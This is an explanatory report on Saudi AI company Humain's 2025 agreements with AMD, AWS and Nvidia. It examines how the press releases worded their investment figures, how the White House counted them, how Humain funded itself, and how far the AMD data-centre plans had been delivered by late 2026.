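# Humain's $10 billion AMD deal and $5 billion AWS "AI Zone": what was announced, doubted and delivered

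## What Humain, AMD, AWS and Nvidia announced in May 2025

Humain is a Saudi Arabian artificial intelligence company that builds data centres and sells computing power and AI software. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it on 12 May 2025. The next day, at an investment forum in Riyadh during a state visit by US President Donald Trump, Humain announced partnerships with three American technology companies. Humain and the chip designer AMD agreed to invest up to $10 billion in AI computing centres. Humain and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, announced plans to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, said Humain would begin its own large build-out with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest processors.

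The two figures total $15 billion. How much of that the companies had committed to spend depends largely on a few verbs and qualifiers in their press releases.

### Humain and the Riyadh forum

Humain announced the deals one day after its launch. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is Saudi Arabia's prime minister and PIF's chairman, unveiled the company and became its chairman. According to PIF's press release, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), Humain would run data centres and cloud services, buy hardware, invest across the industry and develop AI models, including an Arabic large language model (the type of system that generates text for chatbots). It would also "streamline various data center initiatives", which suggests that it took over some existing projects. FTI Consulting, a firm distributing material for PIF in the United States, emailed the release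 to a contact the day it was issued, with a covering note about Trump's visit.

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, had led the technology arm of the oil company Saudi Aramco, as Martin notes in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*. Amin was still in the job in September 2026, when Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) described preparations for a possible stock market listing, with no timetable or size yet. By then Martin was calling PIF Humain's largest shareholder, whereas the launch release had called the company "PIF-owned".

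The Saudi-US Investment Forum lasted one day, Tuesday 13 May, at the King Abdulaziz International Conference Center (Dajani, 2025). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the 18,000 chips there in person (Rogelberg, 2025, *Nvidia’s huge deal with AI startup Humain*). Trump spoke of "multibillion-dollar commercial deals" with Amazon, AMD and others but gave no figure for any of them (Trump, 2025, *Remarks at the Saudi-United States Investment Forum in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) put the whole package, including arms sales, at more than $600 billion.

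### Accelerators, megawatts and commitments

An accelerator is a chip designed for the heavy arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. AMD sells its accelerators under the name Instinct. Nvidia promised Humain its GB300, a Blackwell-generation product that combines GPUs with ordinary processors.

The industry usually measures a data centre by the electrical power it can use, as Gulf News' *Nvidia to send chips to Saudi’s Humain for AI data centres* explains, and for AI sites the unit is the megawatt (MW). The same article gives Amin's target as 1.9 gigawatts (1,900 MW) of data centres by 2030. Megawatts are convenient because a site outlives several generations of chips, but a figure in megawatts can refer to the computers alone or to the whole building with its cooling, and companies often don't specify which.

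A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of intent that is usually not binding and may not lead to a contract. Fox Business' *Trump signs 'strategic economic partnership' with Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported roughly a dozen MoUs and letters of intent in Riyadh that day, under the partnership that Trump and the crown prince signed. None of the three Humain releases called its deal an MoU. AMD announced a "landmark agreement", and AWS and Nvidia each wrote of a "strategic partnership", but neither phrase shows whether anyone had to pay anything.

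A firm commitment is a binding contract that settles who pays how much, for what and by when. Some announcements in this business disclose most of these terms. In October 2025 the London cloud company Nscale (2025) reported a signed deal to provide Microsoft with about 104,000 GB300 GPUs at a leased campus of about 240 MW in Texas, with services starting in the third quarter of 2026. The announcement did not include the price.

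### The three releases

AMD (2025) wrote that "the parties will invest up to $10B" to deploy 500 MW of AI computing capacity over the next five years. Humain would oversee the data centres, power systems and fibre connections. AMD would supply its range of chips and ROCm, the software that programmers use to run AI on them. The sites would stretch from Saudi Arabia to the United States, so not all of the 500 MW was meant for the kingdom. AMD also gave an early milestone of "multi-exaflop capacity by early 2026". An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, but the number a chip can perform depends heavily on how many digits each calculation uses. AMD did not specify this, so the milestone cannot be converted into a number of chips or megawatts.

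AWS and Humain announced "plans to invest $5 billion-plus" in a partnership to build the AI Zone, in a joint release published by Amazon. The zone would contain AWS servers and networks for AI, and AWS services such as Bedrock, through which customers use other companies' AI models. Humain would build products for its own customers on AWS technology, and the two companies would develop a marketplace of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) for the Saudi government. The release included no completion date and no figures for megawatts or chips, and estimates of the zone's size came only later.

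The same release covered an older, separate project, the AWS Region, a set of general cloud data centres that Amazon had announced in 2024 at a cost of $5.3 billion. Amazon described the AI Zone as an investment on top of the Region. The Region was already under construction and due in 2026. At the end of August 2026, Combs reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) that AWS's Saudi cloud project was ready to launch that year.

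Nvidia's announcement included no financial figures. Nvidia (2025) wrote that Humain "is making a major investment" in data centres in Saudi Arabia with a projected capacity of up to 500 MW. The data centres would house "several hundred thousand" of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs, installed over five years. The first phase would be a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300s. Nvidia and Humain also promised training for thousands of Saudis and a platform for simulating factories and robots.

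Side by side, the terms look like this:

| | AMD and Humain | AWS and Humain | Nvidia and Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "will invest up to" | "plans to invest" | "is making a major investment" |
| Who pays | "The parties" | Both, as a "joint investment" | Humain |
| How much | Up to $10 billion | "$5 billion-plus" | No figure |
| For what | 500 MW of computing centres, from Saudi Arabia to the United States | An AI Zone in Saudi Arabia, AWS services and training | Up to 500 MW of data centres in Saudi Arabia |
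| First step | "Multi-exaflop" capacity by early 2026 | None with a date | 18,000 GB300s, no date |
| Whole programme | Five years | No date | Five years |

The announcement without a dollar sign is the most specific of the three about hardware, and the only one that names a single payer.

The "up to $10B" in the AMD deal is a maximum, so the companies could spend far less and still be consistent with the announcement. The "$5 billion-plus" for the AWS AI Zone is a minimum, but the companies said only that they planned to invest it, so they could change their minds without breaking a promise. Amazon used firmer language elsewhere in the same release, where it wrote that it "is investing" $5.3 billion in the Region and "has committed to train" 100,000 Saudi citizens in cloud computing and AI.

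### What AMD and AWS left out

Neither AMD nor AWS said how the investment would be split between the partners. The split matters because in both deals one partner is also a supplier to the other. Money that Humain pays AMD for chips is revenue for AMD, while cash that AMD puts into data centres is a cost to it. "The parties will invest" could mean either arrangement or a mixture of them, and the division of labour in the release (Humain handles the sites, AMD supplies the chips) doesn't settle which was meant. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, spoke of "our investment with HUMAIN", which suggests that AMD would put in money, but she gave no figure. The two companies turned to a joint venture, which both would own and fund, only later.

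The AWS figure has the same problem, and it also includes spending on things other than buildings and chips. According to the line at the top of Amazon's release, the $5 billion-plus was for "AI infrastructure, AWS services, and AI training and talent development". The release had no breakdown, so the share planned for training is unknown.

Neither company gave a payment schedule or mentioned a purchase order, a quantity of chips or a specific site. AMD's figure was a maximum of $10 billion over five years, with no annual amounts, and AWS gave no time period. AMD also said "initial deployments" were "already underway across key global regions", but didn't name the regions. The claim is odd because Humain had launched only the day before.

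The companies may have signed more than their press releases disclosed, but there is some evidence from shortly afterwards that Humain had not started buying. Amin told the Financial Times later in May that Humain would begin procuring chips from US companies within 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *Saudi Arabia Unveils $10 Billion VC Fund*. EnterpriseAM's summary of the same interview tied that procurement to the first site for Nvidia's 18,000 chips, which Humain wanted to open in 2026. Those chips were the most concrete item in the three announcements, but a couple of weeks later Humain still only intended to buy them, and the purchase also needed a US export licence.

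### AMD's cautionary statement

AMD's release ends with a long paragraph warning investors that its "forward-looking statements" may turn out wrong. Under the "safe harbour" in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors in the United States generally cannot win damages from a listed company over a failed forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and named the important factors that could upset it.

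AMD's safe-harbour statement covered "the expected plans to deploy up to 500 megawatts" and the multi-exaflop milestone. This wording was slightly softer than in the body of the release, which gave the 500 MW without "up to". AMD's list of risks began with government actions such as export regulations and licensing requirements, which were a current concern for advanced chips going to Saudi Arabia. The list also included Intel's market position, exchange rates, cyberattacks and climate change.

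American companies attach paragraphs like this to forecasts of every kind, including forecasts about contracts they have already signed, so its presence does not show that the deal was shaky. Nvidia closed its own Humain release with a similar passage, citing the partnership and its expected benefits. The AWS release has no such passage, but that does not mean the AI Zone was the firmest of the three projects. AMD's statement establishes only that the company presented the 500 MW to its investors as an expectation and accepted no duty to them to make it happen. The safe harbour does not protect claims about the present, such as the one about deployments "already underway".

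### How much power 18,000 GPUs need

Nvidia's first phase was announced in chips and its full programme in megawatts, so readers can easily mistake one for the other unless they do the short conversion between the two units.

Nvidia's GB300 design puts 72 GPUs in a rack, a cabinet about the size of a wardrobe. Lenovo, which sells a version of it, rates the rack at 135 kilowatts under sustained load, with peaks of up to 155. Dividing 18,000 GPUs by 72 gives exactly 250 racks:

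- 250 racks × 135 kW = 33.75 MW, or 6.75% of 500 MW
- 250 racks × 155 kW = 38.75 MW, or 7.75% of 500 MW

Each GPU therefore accounts for roughly 1.9 to 2.2 kilowatts, counting its share of the other processors and switches in the rack.

A data centre must also power equipment outside the racks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that other networking and management machines add 14% to the power of the servers, and that cooling, lighting and electrical losses then multiply the total by 1.4 at peak. The lower figure therefore becomes 33.75 × 1.14 × 1.4, or about 54 MW, which is close to 11% of 500 MW. This result is approximate because Epoch AI based its factors mostly on the previous Nvidia generation, the GB200, and real buildings vary.

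Figures from actual projects fall in the same range. Nscale's Texas campus works out at about 2.3 kilowatts per GB300, so 18,000 of them would need 42 MW. Humain planned on 50 MW for the 18,000 chips, according to PYMNTS's account of the interview, and on about 180,000 chips for the full 500 MW. By any of these methods, the first phase is between 7% and 11% of the programme.

Nvidia's figure of "several hundred thousand" chips also looks too high for 500 MW. At 135 kilowatts a rack, 500 MW would run about 267,000 GB300s, with no power left for cooling. Humain's figure of 180,000 is more realistic, but it falls short of what "several hundred thousand" usually means. Nvidia may have had later chips in mind, or defined the 500 MW more loosely.

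### Common misreadings

On the day of the forum, Ali (2025) reported in *Nvidia to ship 18,000 AI GPUs for $10 billion Saudi AI project* that the 18,000 GPUs would power a 500 MW facility under a $10 billion Saudi programme covering both Nvidia and AMD. This is wrong on two points. Based on the conversion, the chips would fill only about a tenth of such a facility. The $10 billion figure appears only in AMD's announcement, where it refers to AMD-based computing centres. Nvidia published no price, so its chips should not be included in that total.

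AMD and Nvidia each announced 500 MW over five years with Humain on the same day. MEED's *PIF's Humain and US chipmakers seal multibillion-dollar deals* described Nvidia's capacity as separate from AMD's and similar in size, though the matching figures surely made it easier to assume that this was one project with two suppliers. If both plans were built in full, they would total 1,000 MW, a little over half of Amin's 1.9 GW target for 2030, provided the AMD sites abroad count towards it.

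AMD's release described an agreement of up to $10 billion, but even careful reports tended to omit "up to". Rogelberg wrote that AMD had signed a $10 billion collaboration, and PYMNTS called it a $10 billion joint venture.

"AI Zone" is the name of the AWS project, though the AMD deal is sometimes called that too. AMD called its plan a "network of AMD-based AI computing centers". It listed "modular data center zones" as one component, which may explain the confusion. AMD's network was to extend as far as the United States, while AWS and Humain planned their zone only for Saudi Arabia.

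Amazon called the $5 billion a joint investment with Humain, and PYMNTS, citing a Bloomberg report, also said both companies were putting money in. It is probably mistaken for Amazon's money alone because the Region, a separate project that Amazon is funding itself, has a similar price of $5.3 billion. Together the two projects would be worth more than $10 billion if both went ahead, with Humain responsible for an undisclosed part of the AI Zone. The Bloomberg story in Gulf News added to the confusion by putting Amazon's 2024 pledge at $10 billion, almost double the figure in Amazon's own release.

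## How the sums were counted and why critics doubted them

On the day of the Riyadh forum, the White House announced that Saudi Arabia had committed to invest $600 billion in the United States, and counted AMD towards that total. Journalists who tried to reproduce the figure from the published deals could account for only about half of it. Some analysts also doubted that the kingdom, which Humain depended on for its money, could afford its promises.

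### AMD's place in the $600 billion

The White House gave a partial breakdown in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment*. One entry grouped AMD with Google, Oracle, Salesforce, Uber and DataVolt, a Saudi data centre developer. The six companies were "committing to invest $80 billion" in technology "in both countries".

The White House presented the $600 billion as Saudi investment in the United States, but five of the six companies in the $80 billion entry are American, and some of their money was going to Saudi Arabia. AMD's part is presumably the Humain deal, which also covered both countries, but the White House did not mention Humain or say how much of the $80 billion came from each company. If it counted AMD's full $10 billion, the deal made up an eighth of the $80 billion and 1.7% of the $600 billion.

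The wording in the fact sheet was also firmer than AMD's own, with "committing to invest" in place of "up to."

Neither Amazon nor Nvidia appears in the group. The White House may have counted the AI Zone among the "many other deals" it mentioned but did not list, or it may have left the zone out, which would have been reasonable for a project entirely in Saudi Arabia. Nobody can trace the AWS money in the $600 billion.

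The entries that do carry a figure are these:

| Entry in the fact sheet | $ billion | Kind of deal |
|---|---|---|
| US arms and military services | 142 | Saudi purchase |
| Six technology companies, including AMD | 80 | Investment "in both countries" |
| DataVolt's data centres and energy projects | 20 | Saudi investment in the US |
| GE Vernova gas turbines and energy equipment | 14.2 | Saudi purchase |
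| Three funds for energy, aerospace and sport | 14 | Investment, mainly in the US |
| Shamekh IV Solutions, medical fluids | 5.8 | Investment, including a Michigan plant |
| Boeing aircraft | 4.8 | Saudi purchase |
| American engineering firms' work in Saudi Arabia | 2 | Saudi purchase |
| **Total** | **282.8** | |

### Checks on the total

Axios' *Trump claims victory on squishy Saudi investment promises* did this addition at the time and also reached $282.8 billion. That leaves $317.2 billion, more than half of the announced $600 billion, without a named deal. When Axios asked for more detail, the White House declined and repeated the $600 billion figure.

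Even $282.8 billion may be too high. DataVolt appears in two entries, and the White House did not make clear whether DataVolt's $20 billion for American data centres is also part of the group's $80 billion. If it is, the list adds up to $262.8 billion.

Much of the list is Saudi purchases of American goods and services, not investment. These purchases total $163 billion, most of it for weapons. Entries that describe investment wholly or largely in the United States total $39.8 billion, about 14% of the list. For comparison, the White House put Saudi direct investment in the country at $9.5 billion in 2023.

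Signs at the forum put the deals at more than $300 billion, according to *Trump and MBS tout $1 trillion pledge as details remain elusive* (Dlouhy, Lowenkron and colleagues, 2025), a Bloomberg report that Fortune carried. The White House had given $600 billion a few hours earlier, and Trump and the crown prince were both talking about $1 trillion, roughly the size of the Saudi economy. So there were three official totals on the same day. The lowest is close to the Axios sum, which suggests that the organisers had counted much the same deals, but the total alone can't confirm that.

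Magid, Saini and Mills of Reuters added up every specific deal the parties had announced across Trump's whole Gulf tour, which went on from Saudi Arabia to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Corporate agreements, many of them non-binding MoUs, came to as much as $549 billion. Arms sales to Saudi Arabia and Qatar brought the total close to $730 billion, a little over a third of the White House's figure of more than $2 trillion.

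Reuters also found examples of how such totals grow. The oil company Saudi Aramco announced 34 agreements with American companies worth up to $90 billion, but most were non-binding MoUs with no value attached. One that did involve a definite quantity, a 20-year purchase of liquefied natural gas, had been public for months. By contrast, Reuters treated Qatar Airways' $96 billion order for Boeing jets as a concrete new deal.

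These checks cover only what governments and companies disclosed, and Reuters could not rule out further unpublished agreements. The missing $317.2 billion is therefore unexplained, but the checks do not show that it never existed.

The official total kept rising anyway. In November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the Saudi commitment would grow to almost $1 trillion. In *Saudi Arabia's Mohammed bin Salman Got a Lot from Trump*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Michael Ratney called this a "trillion-dollar soundbite". He noted that the crown prince had actually spoken of agreements that would "create a lot of investment opportunities", and had given no time frame.

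### The critics and the earlier pledges

Justin Alexander, director of the consultancy Khalij Economics, told Reuters: "The amounts are inflated, possible spending is counted as actual". This criticism applies to the AMD deal, because the White House presented a maximum as a commitment. Alexander added that most of the solid deals would have gone ahead under any president, but that affects who deserves credit for them, not whether the money is real.

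Firas Maksad of Eurasia Group, another consultancy, predicted that deals with "no real return on investment" would be shelved once they had served their political purpose. How much this threatens the Humain projects depends on whether they can make money. AMD and AWS had an obvious commercial interest in selling chips and cloud services, whatever the politics, but Humain needed customers for the computing power it was going to buy.

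Asked about the figures, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly called Trump the "Dealmaker in Chief" and said the agreements were "great news for American companies and workers". She did not explain how officials had reached the total. Ali Shihabi, a Saudi commentator who was invited to greet Trump in Riyadh, gave Dlouhy and colleagues a better defence, arguing that people should look past the monetary value because the visit strengthened economic, political and security ties between the countries. That may well be true, but it does not support the figures.

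Critics could point to Trump's first term, when he said Saudi Arabia had agreed to $450 billion in deals. According to Arab Gulf States Institute data cited by Magid and colleagues, trade and investment between the two countries came to less than $300 billion from 2017 to 2020. The comparison is rough. The $300 billion includes ordinary trade that would have happened without any pledge, so the pledges produced less than that. But some of the deals were meant to run for longer than four years, and the figure leaves out any later payments.

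Arms sales are easier to check because governments have to process each one. Trump celebrated about $110 billion in arms sales on his 2017 visit to Riyadh. By 2018 the United States and Saudi Arabia had initiated $14.5 billion, or 13%.

Axios cited the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, which promised $10 billion for a factory in Wisconsin during Trump's first term but had invested less than $1 billion there by May 2025. Foxconn's pledge resembles AMD's more closely than the Gulf pledges do, since it was a single technology company's promise of the same size.

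All of this criticism concerns the totals. Axios, Bloomberg and Reuters did not examine the terms of the AMD or AWS deals, and neither did Alexander or Maksad in the remarks Reuters quoted. Arab Center Washington DC's *Deals Without Guarantees* comes closest, mentioning the partnership between Amazon and Humain as an example of cooperation on AI, but its argument is about the $600 billion as a whole.

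Doubts about the $600 billion total don't by themselves discredit the two Humain deals. Reuters found that many of the corporate agreements were non-binding memorandums of understanding, but did not put AMD's or Amazon's among them, and neither company had used that term. The two deals together are worth 2.5% of the $600 billion, so both could be firm, or both empty, whether or not the total is inflated. Their own press releases give better reasons for doubt, because they qualify the commitments with "up to" and "plans to".

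### Could Humain pay?

The Arab Center mainly argued that Saudi Arabia did not have $600 billion to invest. Annual government spending rarely exceeded $350 billion, PIF held about $925 billion in assets, and the government expected a deficit of more than $67 billion in 2025. The underlying problem was the price of oil. Crude was selling for around $62 a barrel at the time of the forum, and Bloomberg Economics estimated that the kingdom needed at least $96 to balance its budget.

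This argument is strong against the $600 billion figure but much weaker against the $10 billion one. Even if Humain had paid the whole AMD sum itself, spread evenly over five years, it would have spent $2 billion a year, about 0.2% of PIF's assets. PIF could have provided that money, but it was less clear that it would want to. Bloomberg put the cost of the crown prince's plans for the Saudi economy at close to $2 trillion, and Humain had also promised to spend on Nvidia and AWS projects.

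By September 2026 PIF was trying to spend less on companies like Humain. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain was turning to outside investors after a year in which the state had supplied most of its capital. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF had been explicit that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign".

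The largest of Humain's plans for replacing that money was a stock market listing. Amin, the chief executive, had said in October 2025 that he wanted to list the company in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and in September 2026 he was assembling a team to prepare for it. A listing would give Humain permanent capital and might also make its borrowing cheaper, because listed companies publish audited accounts. Davis saw a problem with the timing, because in 2029 Humain would be asking the public to buy shares with its data centres half built and most of the spending still to come.

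A listing in 2029 would also come late for the AMD deal, whose five years run out in 2030.

The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, reported that Humain hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion from local and international investors for a data centre fund. The fund would help pay for 250 MW of capacity that Humain was building with a Saudi contractor, Al Moammar Information Systems, and the partners might eventually expand this to 1 GW.

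Partners could also bring their own capital. In October 2025 Humain agreed to build data centres with AirTrunk, which is owned by the investment firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) put the initial investment at about $3 billion.

A shortage of cash is only one explanation for this search. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that it also had to do with American export controls. The United States had recently given the United Arab Emirates a status that lets G42, an Emirati AI company, buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. Saudi Arabia had no such status. Soliman thought Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington, though he said they would also help finance construction.

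Meanwhile, Humain had not cut its plans to match a tighter budget. It told Bloomberg in September 2026 that it was on schedule despite the war between the United States and Iran, and that it still aimed for 1.9 GW by 2030. Two months later, its stated target for 2030 was 3 GW. According to official figures, all the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 MW in early 2026. Humain also wanted to launch a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more by the end of 2026, unrelated to the $10 billion AMD deal.

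### Aramco's $2.6 billion

The first big injection of new money came from Saudi Aramco, which completed its acquisition of 49% of Humain on 1 November 2026, while PIF kept 51%. Aramco agreed to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus AI, computing and digital assets whose value the companies did not disclose.

Aramco's cash contributions for its 49% stake go to Humain rather than to PIF, which gives Humain money to spend. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reproduces the full press release, which describes the contributions as going "from Aramco to HUMAIN". News reports such as Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) described the deal as a purchase, which could suggest that Aramco had paid PIF for its shares. The release did not specify how much of the cash had arrived by the closing date.

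The price gives a rough idea of what Humain was worth. If $2.6 billion bought 49%, then the whole company was worth:

- $2.6 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ $5.3 billion

This is a minimum, because Aramco also contributed other assets. For Humain to be worth $10 billion, those assets would have to be worth about $2.3 billion, bringing Aramco's total contribution to $4.9 billion. The estimate is also weak because the Saudi state controls both Aramco and PIF, so no independent investor has tested the price.

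On the cash figure alone, the AMD deal's $10 billion headline sum was nearly twice Humain's value, even after 18 months of growth, so Humain could not have funded the full sum from its own resources. Aramco's cash would cover about a quarter of it if Humain spent the money on nothing else. The deal was still possible, because companies routinely build things worth more than themselves by borrowing and sharing the cost with partners, and Humain's share of the $10 billion was undisclosed.

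Aramco could afford to put in more. It generated $28.2 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running the business and investing in it) in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026). The $2.6 billion is about 9% of that. Aramco also expects to use Humain's computing power in its own operations, so Humain gained a likely customer as well as the money.

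### The infrastructure loans

A week after Aramco's deal closed, Humain signed two loan agreements with the National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra, a state lender chaired by the Saudi economy minister. Together they allow Humain to borrow up to SAR 2.5 billion, or $667 million. CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Up to $293.3 million to buy and install GPUs, for about 25 MW of computing capacity.
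- Up to $373.3 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections, which could eventually serve data centres with up to 1 GW of capacity.

More than half of the money is therefore for electricity supply, and the power lines could serve 40 times as much computing as the first loan would buy. Building the grid first makes sense because data centres need a connection and connections take years, but it means the loans will put relatively few chips into service. The 25 MW is a twentieth of the 500 MW in the AMD deal. At the same rate, about $11.7 million per megawatt, GPUs for all 500 MW would require almost $5.9 billion in loans, and possibly other funding, because the loan may not cover the full price of the chips. CairoScene doesn't name a chipmaker in its account of the terms, so there is no basis for linking the first loan to either AMD or Nvidia.

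Both loan amounts are maximums, like the AMD figure. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog post, notes that the parties have not disclosed the interest rate, the length of the loans or how much Humain has drawn. The loans' legal standing has changed, however. In January 2026 HUMAIN and Infra (2026) announced a framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW, on "non-binding financing terms". Ten months later they had signed agreements for about 56% of that sum.

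Aramco's investment began the same way, with a "non-binding term sheet" that PIF and Aramco announced in October 2025. They took about a year to complete the deal. A non-binding announcement from Humain can evidently lead to a contract, but in both of these cases the Saudi state also controlled the other party. The listing and the $2.5 billion fund, which would bring in private investors, were still plans when Hancock described them in September.

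## What became of the AMD deal

Ten billion dollars for 500 MW is $20 million per megawatt. That would probably have covered AMD's hardware, but only about half the cost of complete data centres.

The best available yardstick comes from Humain itself. In May 2025 Amin told the Financial Times that Humain's build-out would cost around $77 billion, according to EnterpriseAM. The summary mentions two targets, 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, without making clear which one the money was for, and the answer changes the cost a great deal:

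- $77 billion ÷ 1,900 MW ≈ $40.5 million per MW
- $77 billion ÷ 6,600 MW ≈ $11.7 million per MW

A later AMD deal suggests that the higher figure is right. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with up to 6 GW of GPUs. VectorShift's *2025 Q3 summary*, a digest of AMD's results, put the potential revenue at "well over $100 billion". If that is for all 6 GW, AMD's products alone cost at least $16.7 million per MW. Humain could hardly build whole data centres for $11.7 million per MW when the chips cost more than that, so Amin's $77 billion either covered 1.9 GW or left out the chips.

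At these prices, 500 MW would require at least $8.3 billion of AMD hardware and cost about $20 billion in total. Buying that hardware would leave at most $1.7 billion of the full $10 billion, or $3.3 million per MW, for buildings, cooling, power and networks. The partners could instead use the $10 billion to complete about 247 MW.

Both prices are rough. Amin was estimating the cost of a programme with several chip suppliers, and OpenAI is buying a newer generation of chips than the one AMD was selling in May 2025. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each as it takes delivery, which works like a discount. But the gap between $20 million and $40 million is too wide for rounding to explain. The $10 billion makes sense for 500 MW if it counted only the partners' own money and they borrowed the rest, or if it excluded sites that Humain was going to build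 anyway. AMD didn't say whether either was the case.

### Conflicting accounts from the first day

*Saudi forms AI-focused $10B joint venture with AMD*, in the trade publication Middle East AI News, described a rather different deal from the one in AMD's release. It drew on an interview with Keith Strier, AMD's senior vice president for global AI markets, and described a new Saudi-based company, with the American network equipment maker Cisco as a partner, that would install 50 MW by the end of 2025 and "a minimum of" 500 MW over five years.

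AMD's release mentioned neither a joint venture nor the 50 MW, and its warning to investors treated 500 MW as a maximum.

Strier himself used the term "joint venture" in the interview, so the outlet did not make it up. AMD and Humain probably intended to form one but had not agreed the terms, which would explain why AMD kept it out of a document that investors would rely on. Middle East AI News expected more details "in the coming weeks", but the companies took six months to announce even a plan.

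In June 2025 Amin repeated the 50 MW deadline at an AMD event and promised another 50 MW every quarter after that. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034* (2025) also reported that the AMD venture would reach 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034. This looks like a mix-up, since Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) gives much the same numbers for Humain as a whole. The numbers also exceed the promised pace, since adding 50 MW a quarter from the end of 2025 would produce only 1,050 MW by the end of 2030.

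Amin also announced in June that construction had begun on two campuses in Riyadh, with 11 data centres of 200 MW each. Five months later he told Reuters that construction had not yet started on "the various projects". Both statements could be true if the campuses were Humain's own and the later remark was about the joint venture; otherwise, his June announcement was premature.

### The joint venture with Cisco

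On 19 November 2025 AMD (2025) announced "plans to establish a joint venture" with Cisco and Humain. The venture would build up to 1 GW of capacity by 2030, twice the amount in the May deal. It would start operating in 2026, and its first phase of 100 MW would use the MI450, an accelerator from AMD's MI400 series. All three companies would invest in the venture, and AMD and Cisco would be its exclusive technology partners.

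The chief executives said in an interview for Reuters' *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025) that Humain would lead the venture, with AMD and Cisco as minority shareholders sharing in its profits and losses. This partly answered a question left open in May, because AMD would now be risking some of its own money as well as selling chips. The executives did not disclose how much.

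Luma AI, a start-up that makes video-generating models, had already contracted to buy the venture's entire 100 MW, according to Amin. That contract is better evidence of demand than anything in the May announcement, but Luma was not an independent customer. Humain led a $900 million funding round for Luma, according to Middle East AI News, so Luma could be paying for some of its computing with money that Humain invested in it.

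The November plan did not include the American sites, which AMD had mentioned in May and Middle East AI News had described as the first location abroad. AMD now placed the full 1 GW in Saudi Arabia. The companies did not announce that they had cancelled the American sites, and they could still build there outside the venture.

### The system that went live

AMD, Cisco and Humain announced on 31 August 2026 that a system using AMD's MI355X accelerators was running in Saudi Arabia. AMD (2026) described it as a production system that was already "serving HUMAIN customers in the Kingdom and beyond". Humain rents out the chips for training AI models and for running trained models (inference). Cisco supplied the network, and later told investors that the system was in production, according to AlphaSense's *Cisco Systems Inc Earnings*, a summary of a Cisco results call.

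The three companies did not publish the system's size. The best clue is a remark by Amin, reported by Middle East AI News, that Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs in 2026. Each MI355X can draw up to 1,400 watts, which gives a minimum for the power:

- 13,000 × 1.4 kW = 18.2 MW for the GPUs alone

Cooling and the rest of the site also need power. The estimate of 54 MW for Nvidia's 18,000 chips includes this and works out at 3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 13,000 AMD chips would need 39 MW. Humain's AMD capacity at the end of 2026 should therefore be between 18 and 39 MW, or 4% to 8% of the original 500 MW. It could be lower, because Amin was giving a plan for the year, not a count of the chips running in August.

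Su called it AMD's largest inference cluster outside the United States. That may be true given its size, but it is smaller than the 50 MW that was supposed to be running eight months earlier.

The MI355X belongs to the MI350 generation, which Amin and Su had hinted at using in June 2025. The live system therefore looks like a late, smaller version of the original 50 MW rather than the 100 MW of MI450s that the partners promised in November. The system may not belong to the joint venture. AMD wrote that Humain was delivering the computing to its customers, and mentioned the venture only when discussing future capacity.

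For that next phase, the partners planned to deploy up to 250 MW of MI400-series chips starting in 2027, with the first capacity coming online in the second half of that year. AMD did not mention the 100 MW phase or Luma, so it is unclear whether Luma's contract carried over.

Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* distinguishes this 250 MW from another 250 MW data centre, which Humain announced at the same conference with the cloud company Together AI. Humain's project with the contractor Al Moammar is also for 250 MW. Adding the three figures together could count some buildings twice.

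### Targets and outcomes

| Target | Announced | Position in December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW by the end of 2025 | May 2025 | 13,000 GPUs planned for 2026, about 18 to 39 MW | Slipped and shrank |
| "Multi-exaflop" capacity by early 2026 | May 2025 | Partners announced a live system on 31 August 2026 | Apparently slipped |
| Another 50 MW every quarter | June 2025 | Next large phase due from the second half of 2027 | Slipped |
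| 500 MW over five years | May 2025 | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Grew |
| Sites from Saudi Arabia to the United States | May 2025 | Venture plans sites in Saudi Arabia | Narrowed |
| 100 MW of MI450s, operating from 2026 | November 2025 | Up to 250 MW of MI400-series chips from 2027 | Replaced |
| Up to 1 GW by 2030 | November 2025 | "On track", according to the partners | Not yet due |

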